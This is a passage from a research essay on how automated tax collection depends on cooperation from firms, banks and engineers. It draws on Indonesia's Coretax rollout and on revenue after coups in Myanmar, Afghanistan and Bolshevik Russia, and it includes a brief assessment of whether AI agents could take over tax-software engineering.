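| Tax that employers withhold | 20 | 95 | 19 |
| VAT and duties on imports and larger firms' sales | 35 | 80 | 28 |
| Profits of registered firms | 15 | 60 | 9 |
| Small traders and cash businesses | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | | 59 |

If the small traders stop paying and payments in the second and third channels fall by half, revenue drops from 59 to 37.5. This 36% loss is more than twice the American figure. It could be larger, because a country like this often relies heavily on import taxes, and someone has to inspect goods at the border.

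In both countries, the estimate assumes that employers will continue to hand over the tax they withhold after the officials who check on them have left. In the United States, this assumption matters more than anything the self-employed might do, because if employers kept a tenth of the tax they withhold, the government would lose more than twice what it receives from income with little or no reporting.

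## Who must still cooperate for an automated tax system to run?

With automation, some tasks need fewer officials, but much of the work has moved elsewhere, and most of the people who now do it don't work for the tax authority. A Chinese firm used to take its paper records to an official, who calculated its VAT. Now its bookkeeper enters each sale, an accounting program formats the data, engineers keep the tax platform running, and a bank transfers the money.

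### How much tax passes through firms?

Businesses pay or remit 87.6% of all tax in the United States, 85.9% in Britain and 93.8% in Germany, according to 2023 figures in Enache's *Taxing Powerhouses*. The OECD average is just over 85%, made up of the taxes that businesses owe themselves, such as corporate income tax and employers' social security contributions (37.8%), and the taxes they collect from workers and customers (47.4%).

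Joel Slemrod and Tejaswi Velayudhan estimated in 2018 that firms in India also remit more than 85% of the country's tax, even though India is poorer and has millions of tiny firms. Relatively few Indians owe income tax, so the government depends heavily on taxes that companies pay or collect.

Public employers withhold part of the remaining tax from civil servants' pay. The government controls this part most securely, because it can collect the money just by paying its own staff less.

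VAT also relies on firms to check on one another. Gupta, Velayudhan and colleagues (2025), in *Limits to VAT Self-Enforcement*, tested how well this works in Delhi by sending randomly chosen taxpayers reminders to pay on time. The reminders raised compliance by 8% on average, but only firms with mostly compliant suppliers responded. Making a late supplier pay is costly, so a firm with many late suppliers may give up. If some firms refused to pay tax, their customers might therefore comply less too.

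### Who runs the software and moves the money?

Small firms often leave payroll to an outside company. ADP, the largest American one, says it pays about one in six workers in the United States, and it can also send their withheld tax to the government. Other firms calculate the tax themselves with software they buy, which the maker must update whenever a tax rate or form changes.

Banks and payment companies process tax payments, and some governments also make them collect the tax. In Costa Rica, card companies withhold a fraction of a shop's card sales and send it to the tax authority as an advance on the shop's sales tax. Brazil plans to go further with split payment, which separates the tax from the seller's share of a payment and sends it directly to the government.

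India's GST Network shows how many organisations a single tax system can depend on. When the government set up the Network as a company in 2013, private financial institutions held 51% of its shares, and the central and state governments held the rest. The governments decided in 2018 to buy out the private shareholders, and the central government and the states now hold half each. But the Network still relied on a private contractor for the engineering. Infosys, an Indian software company, won a contract in 2015 to build the system and run it for five years, and the Network later extended the contract.

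The National Informatics Centre, a government agency, operates the e-way bill portal and the first portal for registering e-invoices. Several private companies have run their own invoice portals since 2023, and others connect firms' accounting software to the Network.

In March 2020, after India's GST portal had repeatedly slowed down, Infosys's chairman presented a repair plan to the GST Council. The Council told the company to assign more skilled staff and finish the repairs by the end of July. The central and state governments could legally change any part of the tax, but they needed Infosys's engineers to make the portal faster.

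### The launch of Coretax in Indonesia

On 1 January 2025, Indonesia moved registration, invoicing, payment and tax returns to one system called Coretax. The tax authority had been developing it since 2020 at a cost of Rp 1.3 trillion, or about $80 million, according to The Jakarta Post's *Coretax under fire amid technical issues, corruption allegations* (2025). The main contractor was a consortium led by LG CNS, a South Korean technology company.

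The last tests of Coretax left little time to fix problems. iTiger's *Meet Coretax, the Controversial Modernization of Indonesia's Tax System* reports that an acceptance test at two regional tax offices finished on 29 November and a trial in all regional offices began on 16 December. An economist at UGM, an Indonesian university, called the preparation hurried.

Firms soon had trouble logging in, uploading invoices and filing returns. Issuing an invoice took up to 10 seconds, according to Seven Stones Indonesia. A shop with 20 customers a day might hardly notice, but at that speed a firm issuing 10,000 invoices one after another would need almost 28 hours.

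MUC's *The Coretax System Remains Troubled, DGT Apologizes* reports that the tax authority apologised, increased the network's capacity and adjusted how companies appoint the people who act for them in the system. An accountant without the right permissions may be unable to file anything for the company, even when the rest of the software works.

Indonesia's tax revenue in January 2025 was Rp 88.99 trillion, 41.86% less than a year earlier, according to MUC's *Tax Revenue Growth in January 2025 Declines by 41.86%* (2025). In mid-February, the government and parliament agreed to bring back the old invoicing and filing systems alongside Coretax. The chair of parliament's finance commission told DDTCNews this was a precaution, partly to protect revenue from further disruption.

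Revenue then recovered. Judging by the finance ministry's running totals, it was about 15% below the previous year's level in February and about 8% above it in March. For 2025 as a whole, it was slightly lower than in 2024. Much of the money missing in January was therefore probably paid late, and the tax authority had encouraged some delay by giving firms more time to pay without a penalty.

### How much of the fall did Coretax cause?

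A government report attributed the January fall to weaker domestic VAT and corporate income tax, according to APSN (2025). This does not explain why those taxes fell, but domestic VAT depends more than most taxes on firms being able to issue invoices. Domestic VAT brought in only Rp 2.58 trillion, about a tenth of all VAT that month, whereas in a normal year it brings in more than the VAT on imports, which firms pay through customs.

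An anonymous tax official told The Jakarta Post (*State revenue nosedives in January and February*, 2025) that revenue at their branch had fallen by 30% in January, mainly because of the new Coretax system. This is one person's account of one office. In October, the finance minister, Purbaya Yudhi Sadewa, also said that Coretax had disrupted revenue in the first few months of the year, DDTCNews reported.

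But Coretax wasn't the only cause. In 2024 Indonesia had changed how employers withhold tax from wages, and the ministry said employers had overpaid by about Rp 16.5 trillion, which they recovered in early 2025. This would explain about a fifth of the Rp 81 trillion shortfall over January and February. Prices for coal and nickel, two of Indonesia's main exports, had also fallen. The economist from UGM added that public distrust of the government was affecting compliance.

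Wage tax refunds tapered off at about the same time as firms regained the old invoicing system, so the recovery in March doesn't show how much the refunds and the loss of that system each contributed to the earlier fall. Domestic VAT receipts were so low in January that Coretax probably caused a large part of that month's fall. The evidence that it caused much of the full-year shortfall is weaker.

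### Who repaired it?

The repairs took much longer than the recovery in revenue. In May 2025, the tax authority expected to fix the faults by the end of July, according to DDTCNews' *Finally! By the End of July, Coretax Will Be Bug-Free* (2025). In October, Purbaya had his own team analyse the system and promised that the team would finish the repairs that month. The following April, Adaninggar (2026) noted in *Absorbing Hundreds of Billions in Budget* that the authority's performance report for 2025 still described technical problems. In July 2026, Purbaya was preparing to lead another round of tests himself, according to Ariesta (2026) in *Purbaya Uji Coba Perbaikan Coretax Pekan Depan*.

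Coretax eventually became usable. Later that July, the authority required taxpayers to use it for all tax processes, according to Antara News' *Indonesia mandates Coretax platform for all tax processes* (2026). By October 2026, taxpayers had filed 13.5 million returns through it that year, and Republika's *Coretax Berhasil Perluas Basis Pajak Indonesia Hingga Dua Juta* (2026) credits it with adding up to two million taxpayers.

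In the first months, the old system protected revenue as much as any repair to the new one. Indonesia could bring it back because the tax authority still had the software and firms still knew how to use it. Denmark had no such easy fallback when its debt collection system, EFI, failed.

### Could AI agents replace the engineers?

AI models are now very good at some of these engineers' work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people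 METR tested.

The output of some tax software is easy to check. For example, an AI agent can rewrite an old program that calculates income tax, run both versions on last year's returns and investigate every difference. It can repeat this millions of times without supervision. A few engineers with AI agents could probably replace a large team for this kind of work.

A new tax law is harder, because the old program can't supply the right answers to test against. Suppose parliament creates a deduction for "home repairs". Someone has to decide whether a new kitchen counts before an agent can test whether the program handles it correctly. An agent could suggest an interpretation, but if it's wrong, the software may pass all its tests and still send out a million wrong bills.

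Evidence on AI's judgement is less encouraging, although models are improving. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

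Models also do worse on ordinary work inside companies than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real projects, like the work of a tax authority, involve unclear instructions, missing records and colleagues who disagree.

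A national tax system also has to be very reliable. Suppose an agent has to make 100 changes to the software for one filing season. The IRS had to make more than that for the 2026 season, some of them late. If the agent had a 99% chance of making each change correctly, and the errors were independent, the chance of no mistakes would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per change, it would be about 90%. Tests would catch some of the mistakes, and human engineers make many too, as Coretax shows. But someone has to notice when the tests are wrong and decide whether to postpone a launch.

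A government could make the agents' job easier by not changing its tax rules. The system would still need security updates, new hardware and repairs when a bank changed its software. AI could also add a dependency on a foreign supplier, because an American company can cut off agents that run on its servers. A government can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but the best of these are some months behind the leading models, and the government would need people to run them.

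### How easily could each group refuse?

The table compares what would happen if each group stopped cooperating.

| Group | Effect of a refusal | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Large employers and other large firms | Withheld tax and VAT stay in their accounts from the next payment date | Debit the accounts, arrest directors or take over the firm |
| Small firms | Little effect from each one | Block their invoices, but it can't visit them all |
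| Makers of payroll and accounting software | Little effect until a rate or form changes | Postpone the change or order another supplier to help |
| Banks and payment companies | Payments stop, and so do orders to seize money | Threaten their licences, replace their managers or use the central bank |
| Engineers and contractors | Little effect at first, then longer breakdowns | Hire replacements, use AI agents or leave the rules unchanged |

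A single large firm can keep far more money from the government than a single tax official can. The IRS's enforcement revenue in fiscal 2025 averaged about $4.8 million per member of its audit and collection staff. An employer with 100,000 workers who each owe $1,000 a month in withheld tax must hand over $100 million every month. If it missed one payment, it would keep about as much as 20 of these staff bring in over a year.

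But such a refusal is easy to detect and punish. The tax authority's computer would show the missing payment the next day, and the state knows where the firm's directors live and can seize its offices and bank accounts. An inspector who quietly stops looking for hidden income leaves no such record. A government could threaten the heads of the ten largest banks in an afternoon, but to make thousands of inspectors do their jobs well, it needs supervisors who are willing to check on them.

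The threat works only if the firm's own staff carry out the order. A bank's chief executive probably can't process a million tax payments alone, and the bank's engineers could resign or report a fault. The government also needs banks for enforcement, because it normally punishes a firm that won't pay by taking money from its bank account. If large firms and banks refused together, the government would have to take over the banks before it could collect from the firms.

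Foreign companies are harder to threaten, since their owners and much of their staff may be abroad. But a prepared government can sometimes do without them. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, their cards kept working for purchases inside Russia, because a Russian state-owned network already processed those payments.

Engineers may have the safest way to refuse, which is to work slowly. In 2021, India's finance ministry summoned the head of Infosys because a new income tax portal was still failing more than two months after its launch, and gave the company about three more weeks to fix it. A government can threaten a contractor this way, but it may not know whether a repair is late because the problem is hard or because someone doesn't want to solve it. Coretax missed its repair deadlines for over a year, with no evidence that the engineers were trying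 to obstruct the government.

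## Do people keep paying rulers who have seized power?

Employers, banks and engineers could disrupt an automated tax system, but people don't always refuse a new ruler when they could. Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021, and tax revenue fell by about a third that year. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and within three years were collecting more than the government they had replaced. The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in November 1917, found the finance officials on strike, and came to rely on printing money and taking goods by force.

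Revenue can fall after a seizure of power because officials stop work, taxpayers refuse to pay, or the economy collapses and leaves less to tax. These usually happen together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. A ruler who controls border crossings or gas fields may lose less revenue, since a few guarded places can supply much of the money.

### Myanmar's strike and tax boycott

Tax revenue in Myanmar fell by 35%, from 7.3 trillion to 4.7 trillion kyat, in the fiscal year to September 2021, according to the World Bank's *Myanmar Fiscal Monitoring* (2022). Income tax fell by 40% and commercial tax, a tax on sales, by 25%. These figures include the first four months of that year, before the army took power.

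Hundreds of thousands of civil servants went on strike after the coup in Myanmar, as Frontier Myanmar's *All I want is a shower* reports. By July, the junta was struggling to issue bills or collect taxes, according to AFP's *Myanmar electricity grid losing spark as people power bites* (2021). It is unclear how many tax officials joined the strike. Their director general, Min Htut, stayed in his job and said a tax boycott would have little effect.

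The boycott began among ordinary people. In March, ousted members of parliament supported it by declaring taxes suspended until the end of September and ordering officials to stop collecting them. Frontier Myanmar's *Tax chief brushes off public campaign to starve the regime of revenue* describes how the boycott worked in restaurants, which usually paid commercial tax by buying stamps from the tax office and sticking them on receipts. A customer could ask for a receipt without a stamp, and many restaurants stopped charging the tax altogether. One had bought 30 million kyat of stamps before the coup, and an employee said it wouldn't buy any more.

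In April 2022, 69% of the 473 firms in a World Bank survey said they had paid no tax in the previous three months, up from 53% just before the coup. Some of these firms were probably boycotting, but others may have had no profits to tax. The share fell to 57% a year later. The World Bank's *Economic Aftershocks* (2025) reports that 23% of firms were paying in spring 2025, which implies that about 77% were not. Protest alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because a boycott would probably be strongest soon after the coup.

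A rough calculation shows how much of the fall in tax revenue came from the shrinking economy. Tax revenue fell from 6.5% to 4.9% of GDP in the year of the coup. If the government had still collected 6.5% of the smaller GDP, it would have received about 6.2 trillion kyat. The smaller economy accounts for about 1.1 trillion of the 2.6 trillion kyat fall, and the other 1.5 trillion comes from collecting a smaller share of GDP. That 1.5 trillion includes tax lost to strikes and refusals, but also tax lost because profits fell faster than GDP. The World Bank's later figures show a smaller drop in the tax share, from 7.7% to 6.6%, which suggests that the shrinking economy caused more of the fall than this calculation implies.

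### What ended the electricity boycott?

Many people also stopped paying the state for electricity. The National Unity Government, which the ousted politicians had set up to oppose the junta, said that 98% of customers in the Yangon region were refusing to pay. It put the junta's losses at 2 trillion kyat over seven months, according to Radio Free Asia's *Electricity Bill Boycott Denies Myanmar Military US $1 Billion in Power Revenues*. The Independent Economists of Myanmar estimated the losses at about 100 billion kyat a month, or about a third as much over seven months. The opposition had an interest in making the boycott look successful, so the lower estimate may be more accurate.

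The junta responded with force. In Bangkok Post's *Myanmar soldiers collecting bills at gunpoint*, a schoolteacher says four soldiers came to her door and one pointed his gun at her. But cutting off people's electricity seems to have worked on more of them. The junta ordered officials to step up collection in April 2022, and disconnections in Yangon peaked in July. One retired teacher held out until October, when her electricity was cut off and she paid a bill of 2 million kyat. An engineer at the Yangon electricity company said very few people in the city were still refusing to pay, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Electricity boycott buckles in Yangon but powers on in the Dry Zone*.

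The same article reports that many people in the Sagaing and Magway regions, where armed resistance was strong, still weren't paying. Staff didn't dare to collect payment there. In Sagaing town, the company delivered a bill every month. One resident said she didn't keep hers, but would pay immediately if the elected government returned.

The comparison helps to distinguish households that refused to pay from those that couldn't. Poor households in Yangon found the money once they lost their electricity, so many of them had been able to pay all along. The comparison also suggests that they paid because the junta could punish them, not because their view of it had changed. The junta could still collect, but it had to send soldiers or cut off the power, as Levi's theory of quasi-voluntary compliance would predict.

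### How did the junta replace the money?

The World Bank's later figures show how the junta's sources of money changed. The first two columns cover years ending in September, the others cover years ending in March, and the last column contains estimates.

| Percentage of GDP | 2019–20 | 2020–21 | 2022–23 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 7.7 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Other revenue, much of it from state enterprises | 15.0 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
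| Borrowing from the central bank | 0.7 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Borrowing from the public | 4.6 | −1.4 | −2.7 | 0.2 |

Other revenue fell by much more than tax in the year of the coup. State energy companies went from a profit of 419 billion kyat to a loss of 1,235 billion, and the electricity boycott probably contributed to that. The public also stopped lending to the government. The negative figures mean that the government repaid bondholders more than it borrowed from them.

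The central bank filled much of the gap by creating money. Inflation reached 32% in September 2022, up from 7.5% a year earlier, though a falling currency and disrupted trade also raised prices. The junta also cut spending on health and education from 3.6% of GDP in 2020 to 1.8% in the year to March 2023, according to the World Bank's *Myanmar Fiscal Monitoring* (2023).

Natural gas helped the junta most once its price rose. The World Bank estimates that gas exports to China alone may have brought in as much as 1.3% of GDP in the year to March 2023. Foreign buyers pay for this gas, so a boycott in Yangon doesn't affect the income. But the gas fields are running down, and the World Bank's *Shock Amid Fragility* (2026) reports that exports are still weakening and tax collection remains weak. Five years after the coup, the junta could pay for its army, but it had not rebuilt the tax system and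 the deficit had widened to 5.5% of GDP.

### Why did revenue recover in Afghanistan?

In its last years, Afghanistan's previous government collected $2 billion to $3 billion a year in domestic revenue, and foreign grants paid for most of its spending. The Taliban lost nearly all the grants that had gone into the budget. But domestic revenue recovered, from about $420 million in the last four months of 2021 to $2.2 billion in 2022, $3.4 billion in 2024 and about $4 billion in 2025, according to the news site Afghan Paper (2026). Revenue was 19.8% of GDP in 2025, which the World Bank's *Afghanistan's economy shows resilience but living standards are falling* (2026) attributes partly to stronger tax enforcement.

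The Taliban kept the previous government's tax and customs organisations. They sent most of the female staff home, and many skilled officials fled, but there was no mass strike like Myanmar's. The Taliban had also taxed goods on the roads for years before they took Kabul, so they already had people who knew how to collect money from traders.

Import duties are hard to avoid paying at a border crossing. An importer who won't pay has to leave the lorry on the other side, and a few officials with armed guards can collect from everyone who uses the road. Under the Taliban, Afghan customs collected 100 billion afghanis in 11 months of one year, after never collecting more than 72 billion in any previous year, according to South Asia Times' *Afghan customs department collects record 100 billion Afghanis in 11 months*. The finance ministry credited its campaign against corruption and its modernised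 systems. It had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, because if officials had been keeping part of the duties, stopping them could raise revenue without any growth in trade.

Economic growth doesn't explain the recovery in revenue. The economy had grown by 2.7%, which made up only about 10% of the country's earlier losses, according to a World Bank report that Arab News covered. Output per person then fell by 5.6% in 2025, as millions of Afghans returned from abroad. But imports rose by 16% in the first nine months of that fiscal year, which gave the Taliban more goods to tax. Foreign aid may also have helped indirectly. The UN says about $16 billion of humanitarian aid reached the country over five years. This aid bypassed the Taliban's budget but paid for food and services that Afghans would otherwise have had to buy or do without.

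The Taliban seem to be growing less dependent on border taxes. In 2023, the World Bank reported that they relied heavily on these taxes because inland revenue was weak, according to TOLOnews. Customs duties fell in the first half of 2026, after long closures of the crossings with Pakistan. Xinhua's *Afghanistan's economy projected to grow 3 pct in 2026, World Bank says* (2026) reports that total domestic revenue still rose by 10.2%, because inland taxes and non-tax income grew by more than customs duties fell. In June 2026, customs brought in only 2.8 billion of the 17.3 billion afghanis that the Taliban collected, according to Afghanistan International. One month can be unusual, and officials also collect some other taxes at the border, but the Taliban can evidently get money from firms inside the country as well.

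### Russia's officials refuse the Bolsheviks

The Bolsheviks faced the most complete refusal by officials. Finance ministry employees refused to have anything to do with "the power snatchers" and voted to strike, according to a statement reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Strike of State Employees*. Victor Serge, a revolutionary who later wrote a history of these events, says the new government had no offices or officials.

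In *New Director of the State Bank*, Stanislav Pestkovskii (1922) describes going to the Bolsheviks' headquarters to look for a job and finding the new finance ministry there. It consisted of a tired man on a sofa with a sign above him. The man asked about Pestkovskii's earlier career and soon had him appointed director of the State Bank.

The State Bank had money, but its manager and staff refused to recognise the Bolshevik government's authority and wouldn't release the ten million rubles it demanded for urgent needs, according to *How We Got Control of the State Bank* (Ekonomicheskaia zhizn’, 1918). The private banks closed. When Bolshevik commissars entered, the clerks hid the books, removed the money and left, as the American journalist John Reed describes in *Ten Days That Shook the World*. The ministries told employees to return or lose their jobs and pensions. Some stayed away, and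 others came back to sabotage the work.

The Bolsheviks eventually used force to get into the vaults. Different officials had been holding the keys to the State Bank's eight safes, and the government obtained all the keys after its political police arrested officials and searched apartments. Opinion Global's *The Bolsheviks Versus the Deep State* says that the first staff returned to an important finance office after about a month. Most were junior, and they joined couriers and janitors who had never left.

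Rulers who seize power can take the money already in the state's safes, but that doesn't make people pay them tax. In the autumn of 1918, the Bolshevik government announced a one-off levy of ten billion rubles on better-off people but collected only a small part of it. Armed detachments took grain from peasants. The amount of money in circulation roughly doubled during 1918, and as the ruble lost value, peasants had even less reason to sell grain for it.

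The strike was only one cause of this. Russia had been at war since 1914, and revenue covered only about a fifth of government spending in 1917, when the Bolsheviks weren't in power for most of the year. Foreign trade had shrunk, so customs duties couldn't replace other taxes as they did in Afghanistan. The government also lost control of much of the country in the civil war. It would have had great difficulty raising revenue even if every official had stayed at work. Comparing ruble revenue before and after the coup is also misleading, because the ruble was losing value so quickly.

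### Which cause mattered most?

| | Myanmar | Afghanistan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of officials | Probably a moderate effect on tax, larger on electricity bills | Small, because most of the organisation survived | Severe for some months |
| Refusal by taxpayers | Widespread, but weaker where the junta could punish it | No large boycott | Banks resisted and peasants hid grain |
| Economic collapse | At least two-fifths of the first year's fall in tax | Severe, yet revenue rose | Severe, and under way before the coup |
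| Customs and natural resources | Gas and state enterprises softened the loss | Customs supported the recovery | Little help |

Economic collapse was severe in all three countries, so it can't explain why Afghanistan recovered and the others struggled. Unlike the others, Afghanistan kept its officials and had a tax base that soldiers could guard. Three cases are too few to show which of these mattered more. Control of territory also differed, which matters because a ruler who controls the roads can collect taxes on them whatever the tax office does. The Taliban had won a long war and faced little armed resistance afterward, while Myanmar's junta was losing territory.

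Officials may also stay for reasons that have little to do with the new ruler. The engineer in Yangon had joined the protests but did not strike, because his family needed his salary. He felt unsafe at work because resistance groups were attacking electricity offices. One attack in Mandalay killed an employee and a woman who had come to pay her bill.

### What would withholding have changed?

None of these countries had a highly automated tax system, so they provide only indirect evidence about a coup in a country that has one. But Myanmar had withholding, and the boycott there shows some of what happens when people try to refuse a tax that someone else pays on their behalf.

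After the coup, the staff of one non-governmental organisation asked its finance department to stop withholding income tax from their salaries. No employee could have stopped the withholding alone. Min Htut said that if the tax didn't arrive, the owner or financial officer would have to pay it instead. A manager at another organisation said the tax office could seize the property of companies that didn't pay.

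Employers have more to lose than their workers, but they can also face public pressure. When a customer of the fast-food chain Lotteria complained online that staff had refused to leave off the commercial tax, the company gave in the next day.

A simple formula shows how much revenue a boycott could cost. Let w be the share of tax that employers withhold, e the share of withheld tax that they keep back, and r the share of all other tax that people refuse to pay. Then:

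share of revenue lost = w × e + (1 − w) × r

Withholding protects a ruler from the public's refusal to pay only as long as employers cooperate. Suppose people refuse to pay half of the tax they owe directly, while employers hand over all but 5% of the tax they withhold. If employers withhold 70% of all tax, the government loses 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 18.5% of its tax revenue. If they withhold only 20%, it loses 41%. But if employers also keep half of what they withhold, the government loses 50% in both cases.

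Withholding tax from wages would have protected the junta very little, because few people in Myanmar have jobs that make it easy. According to the World Bank, only 28% of workers earned wages in 2025, and about a quarter of those, or about 7% of all workers, had formal jobs. Income tax fell by more than commercial tax after the coup, but this doesn't show that withholding failed, because the income tax figure also includes tax on companies' profits.

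### Could people escape into cash?

Split payment would have made the restaurant boycott harder. Suppose a meal costs 10,000 kyat plus 500 in commercial tax. The restaurant and the customer could leave the tax off under the stamp system, but neither could keep it out of a phone payment under split payment.

The buyer and seller could still agree on 10,000 in cash, as tax evaders already do, but after a coup they would also be doing it in protest. Split payment might therefore push more trade into cash after a coup than an ordinary sales tax would, especially in shops and restaurants. A factory that pays thousands of suppliers and workers would find cash much less practical.

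Cash also depends on the banks, because people need to withdraw it. Myanmar had cash shortages and a banking crisis after the coup. Households there still prefer cash to savings deposits, but the World Bank treats this as a sign of weak banks, so it isn't good evidence of a tax protest.

People who keep their money in cash can still lose some of its value to a ruler through inflation. If prices rise by 32% in a year, 100,000 kyat in cash loses about 24% of its buying power. When the government causes the inflation by creating money to spend, the loss works like a tax on everyone who holds the currency, and it needs no tax officials. People can avoid this loss by holding dollars or gold, which is one reason a government may try to control both. By January 2025, Myanmar's authorities were prosecuting 26 people for illegal currency transactions.

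The finance ministry of Myanmar's opposition set out to cut off the junta's contractual payments, loans and aid as well as its taxes, according to the Stimson Center's *The National Unity Government's Revenue Denial Strategy*. In a country with split payment and near-universal withholding, a similar campaign would gain less by persuading diners to refuse a tax stamp, and would need to persuade large employers, payroll companies and banks.

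## Does automated revenue free rulers from bargaining with taxpayers?

One common explanation for the rise of parliaments is that rulers needed money. A king who couldn't find out what his subjects owned, or couldn't afford to make them pay, gave them some say over policy in return for tax. If software can work out what people owe and collect it, a ruler has less reason to offer anything in return. This matters most after a seizure of power, when taxpayers' cooperation may be one of the few things the new rulers still need from the public.

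### Why would a ruler share power?

In Levi's theory, two things besides the cost of enforcement limit what rulers can collect: their bargaining power over the people whose money they need, and how much they value future revenue. A ruler who expects to lose power next month, for example, has little reason to keep a promise.

In Levi's comparison of medieval France and England, English kings had a weaker position and made concessions to Parliament that French kings avoided. But taxes were easier to collect once Parliament had agreed to them, so the English kings eventually became better at raising money. Automation lowers the cost of enforcing taxes without a parliament's help, which makes that help less valuable to rulers.

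A commentator in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Sociology 924 Reading Interrogations* (2002) objects that Levi tries to explain all behaviour concerning revenue with one formula. The theory is also hard to disprove, because one can always say afterwards that a king who made concessions must have been weak.

Bates and Lien (1985) argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that governments offer better bargains to people who can move their assets out of reach. Suppose a king taxes income from land and wool at 10%. Each brings its owners 1,000 a year, so he collects 100 from landowners and 100 from merchants. He then plans a war that both groups oppose. The landowners can't move their fields, so they still pay 100. The merchants smuggle half their wool abroad and pay only 50. If the war is worth less than 50 to the king, he gives it up to collect the merchants'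 full 100.

Withholding makes wages more like land in this example. Workers can still emigrate or work less, but they can't easily hide their pay.

Levi, Tyler and Saks (2012) argue that legitimacy saves rulers money on coercion and monitoring. If monitoring is cheap, rulers have less to save, so legitimacy may also be less valuable to them.

### Rulers who couldn't see the harvest

Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain in a good year and 50 in a bad one, and the ruler can't tell which kind of year it was. If he demands 40 sacks, the villagers may starve or flee in a bad year, but if he demands only 15, he gives up a lot of grain in a good one. He could ask the villagers what they grew, but they have no reason to answer honestly unless they get something in return.

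*Origins of Early Democracy* (Ahmed and Stasavage, 2020) argues that many early rulers governed with councils because they had difficulty knowing how much their subjects produced. In a standard worldwide sample of 186 societies, the paper found that councils were more common where the land's suitability for crops varied more from place to place, which made harvests harder to guess. Rulers could also send officials to measure production, and societies with such officials were less likely to have councils. According to a *Diplomacy and Commerce* review of Stasavage's later book, consultation was typical of small populations, while rulers of large ones relied on officials.

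Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2017), in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions*, apply a similar idea to the ancient Middle East. They call farming transparent if the elite can easily tell how much a farmer should have produced.

- In Egypt, the height of the Nile flood was a good guide to the harvest. The central government could tell when a farmer or a local governor had sent too little and could punish him, so it had less need to share power or let farmers own land.
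- In southern Mesopotamia, farmers depended on irrigation canals. Local elites could see who received water but a distant king couldn't, so cities kept much of their power.
- In northern Mesopotamia, farmers relied on rain, and even local elites found it hard to judge a harvest. Farmers there more often owned their land.

These cases fit the theory, but they also helped to inspire it, and three regions can differ for many other reasons. *The Rise of Inclusive Political Institutions* tests the theory more broadly, following 44 Mesopotamian polities at half-century intervals from 3050 to 1750 BCE. Its results are consistent with the idea that rulers relied on punishment where they could observe farming and shared more power where they couldn't. The results hardly changed after accounting for trade, conflict and the growth of cities, though evidence about political institutions from this period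 is thin.

A modern tax authority with e-invoices and bank records has far more information about its taxpayers than any pharaoh had. Yet the countries with the best tax data are not the least democratic, which suggests that transparency alone does not lead to autocracy.

### Why are so many high-tax countries democracies?

Denmark's tax authority receives reports of most of its citizens' income, yet Denmark is a stable democracy, and this combination is not unusual. Besley and Persson write that state power, at least the power to raise tax, arguably grew most in the twentieth century, and they treat withholding as an important part of that growth. Over the same century, many of the countries that introduced withholding also extended the vote to women and kept competitive elections.

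Stasavage (2020), in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, attributes this to the order in which institutions developed. Western European assemblies existed before their rulers had strong bureaucracies, so the bureaucracies grew up under some control. In China, officials were measuring and taxing land long before any national assembly existed. They drew "fish scale" maps, named after the pattern the plots made, and the emperor didn't have to ask landowners what they owned.

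On this account, a democracy can adopt e-invoicing without much danger to its parliament. But someone who seizes power there also takes over the invoicing system, and may close the parliament. We can't tell from the theory whether people used to being consulted would then refuse to pay taxes, or for how long.

Oil offers a more recent comparison. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource, such as oil, and so needs little tax from its citizens. Many oil states are autocracies, but they may have been autocracies before they found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder moves to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry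 from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the ruler controls the oil money.

Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the money. *When Capital Buys Intelligence* contrasts Norway with Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil revenue reached ordinary people.

Rulers who don't need tax may still spend money on their citizens. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman use oil money to pay for public jobs and services, which may be cheaper than putting down a revolt. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is plainly untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudis and Omanis cannot, however, vote their rulers out. So a government that no longer needed its people's taxes might still keep them comfortable, but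 they would depend on its goodwill or its fear of unrest.

### Does collecting tax make people demand a say?

It is hard to tell from history whether taxation leads to representation. *Building State and Citizen*, an earlier draft of the paper reporting the best experiment on this question, points out that causation could run the other way, because elites may extend the vote to justify higher taxes. It also notes that people might respond to a tax by moving away or by leaving the complaining to others.

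*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) tested this in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2016 the provincial government sent property tax collectors to neighbourhoods chosen at random from 356. Most residents had never had a formal tax bill before. In the neighbourhoods with the campaign, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% in the others.

Weigel found that the campaign also raised political participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31%, measured by whether people attended town hall meetings with the government or submitted evaluations of its performance. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income, and people in taxed neighbourhoods spent 43% more on it than people elsewhere. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods also came to think the government had more revenue, lost less of it to corruption, and had a greater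 duty to provide public services.

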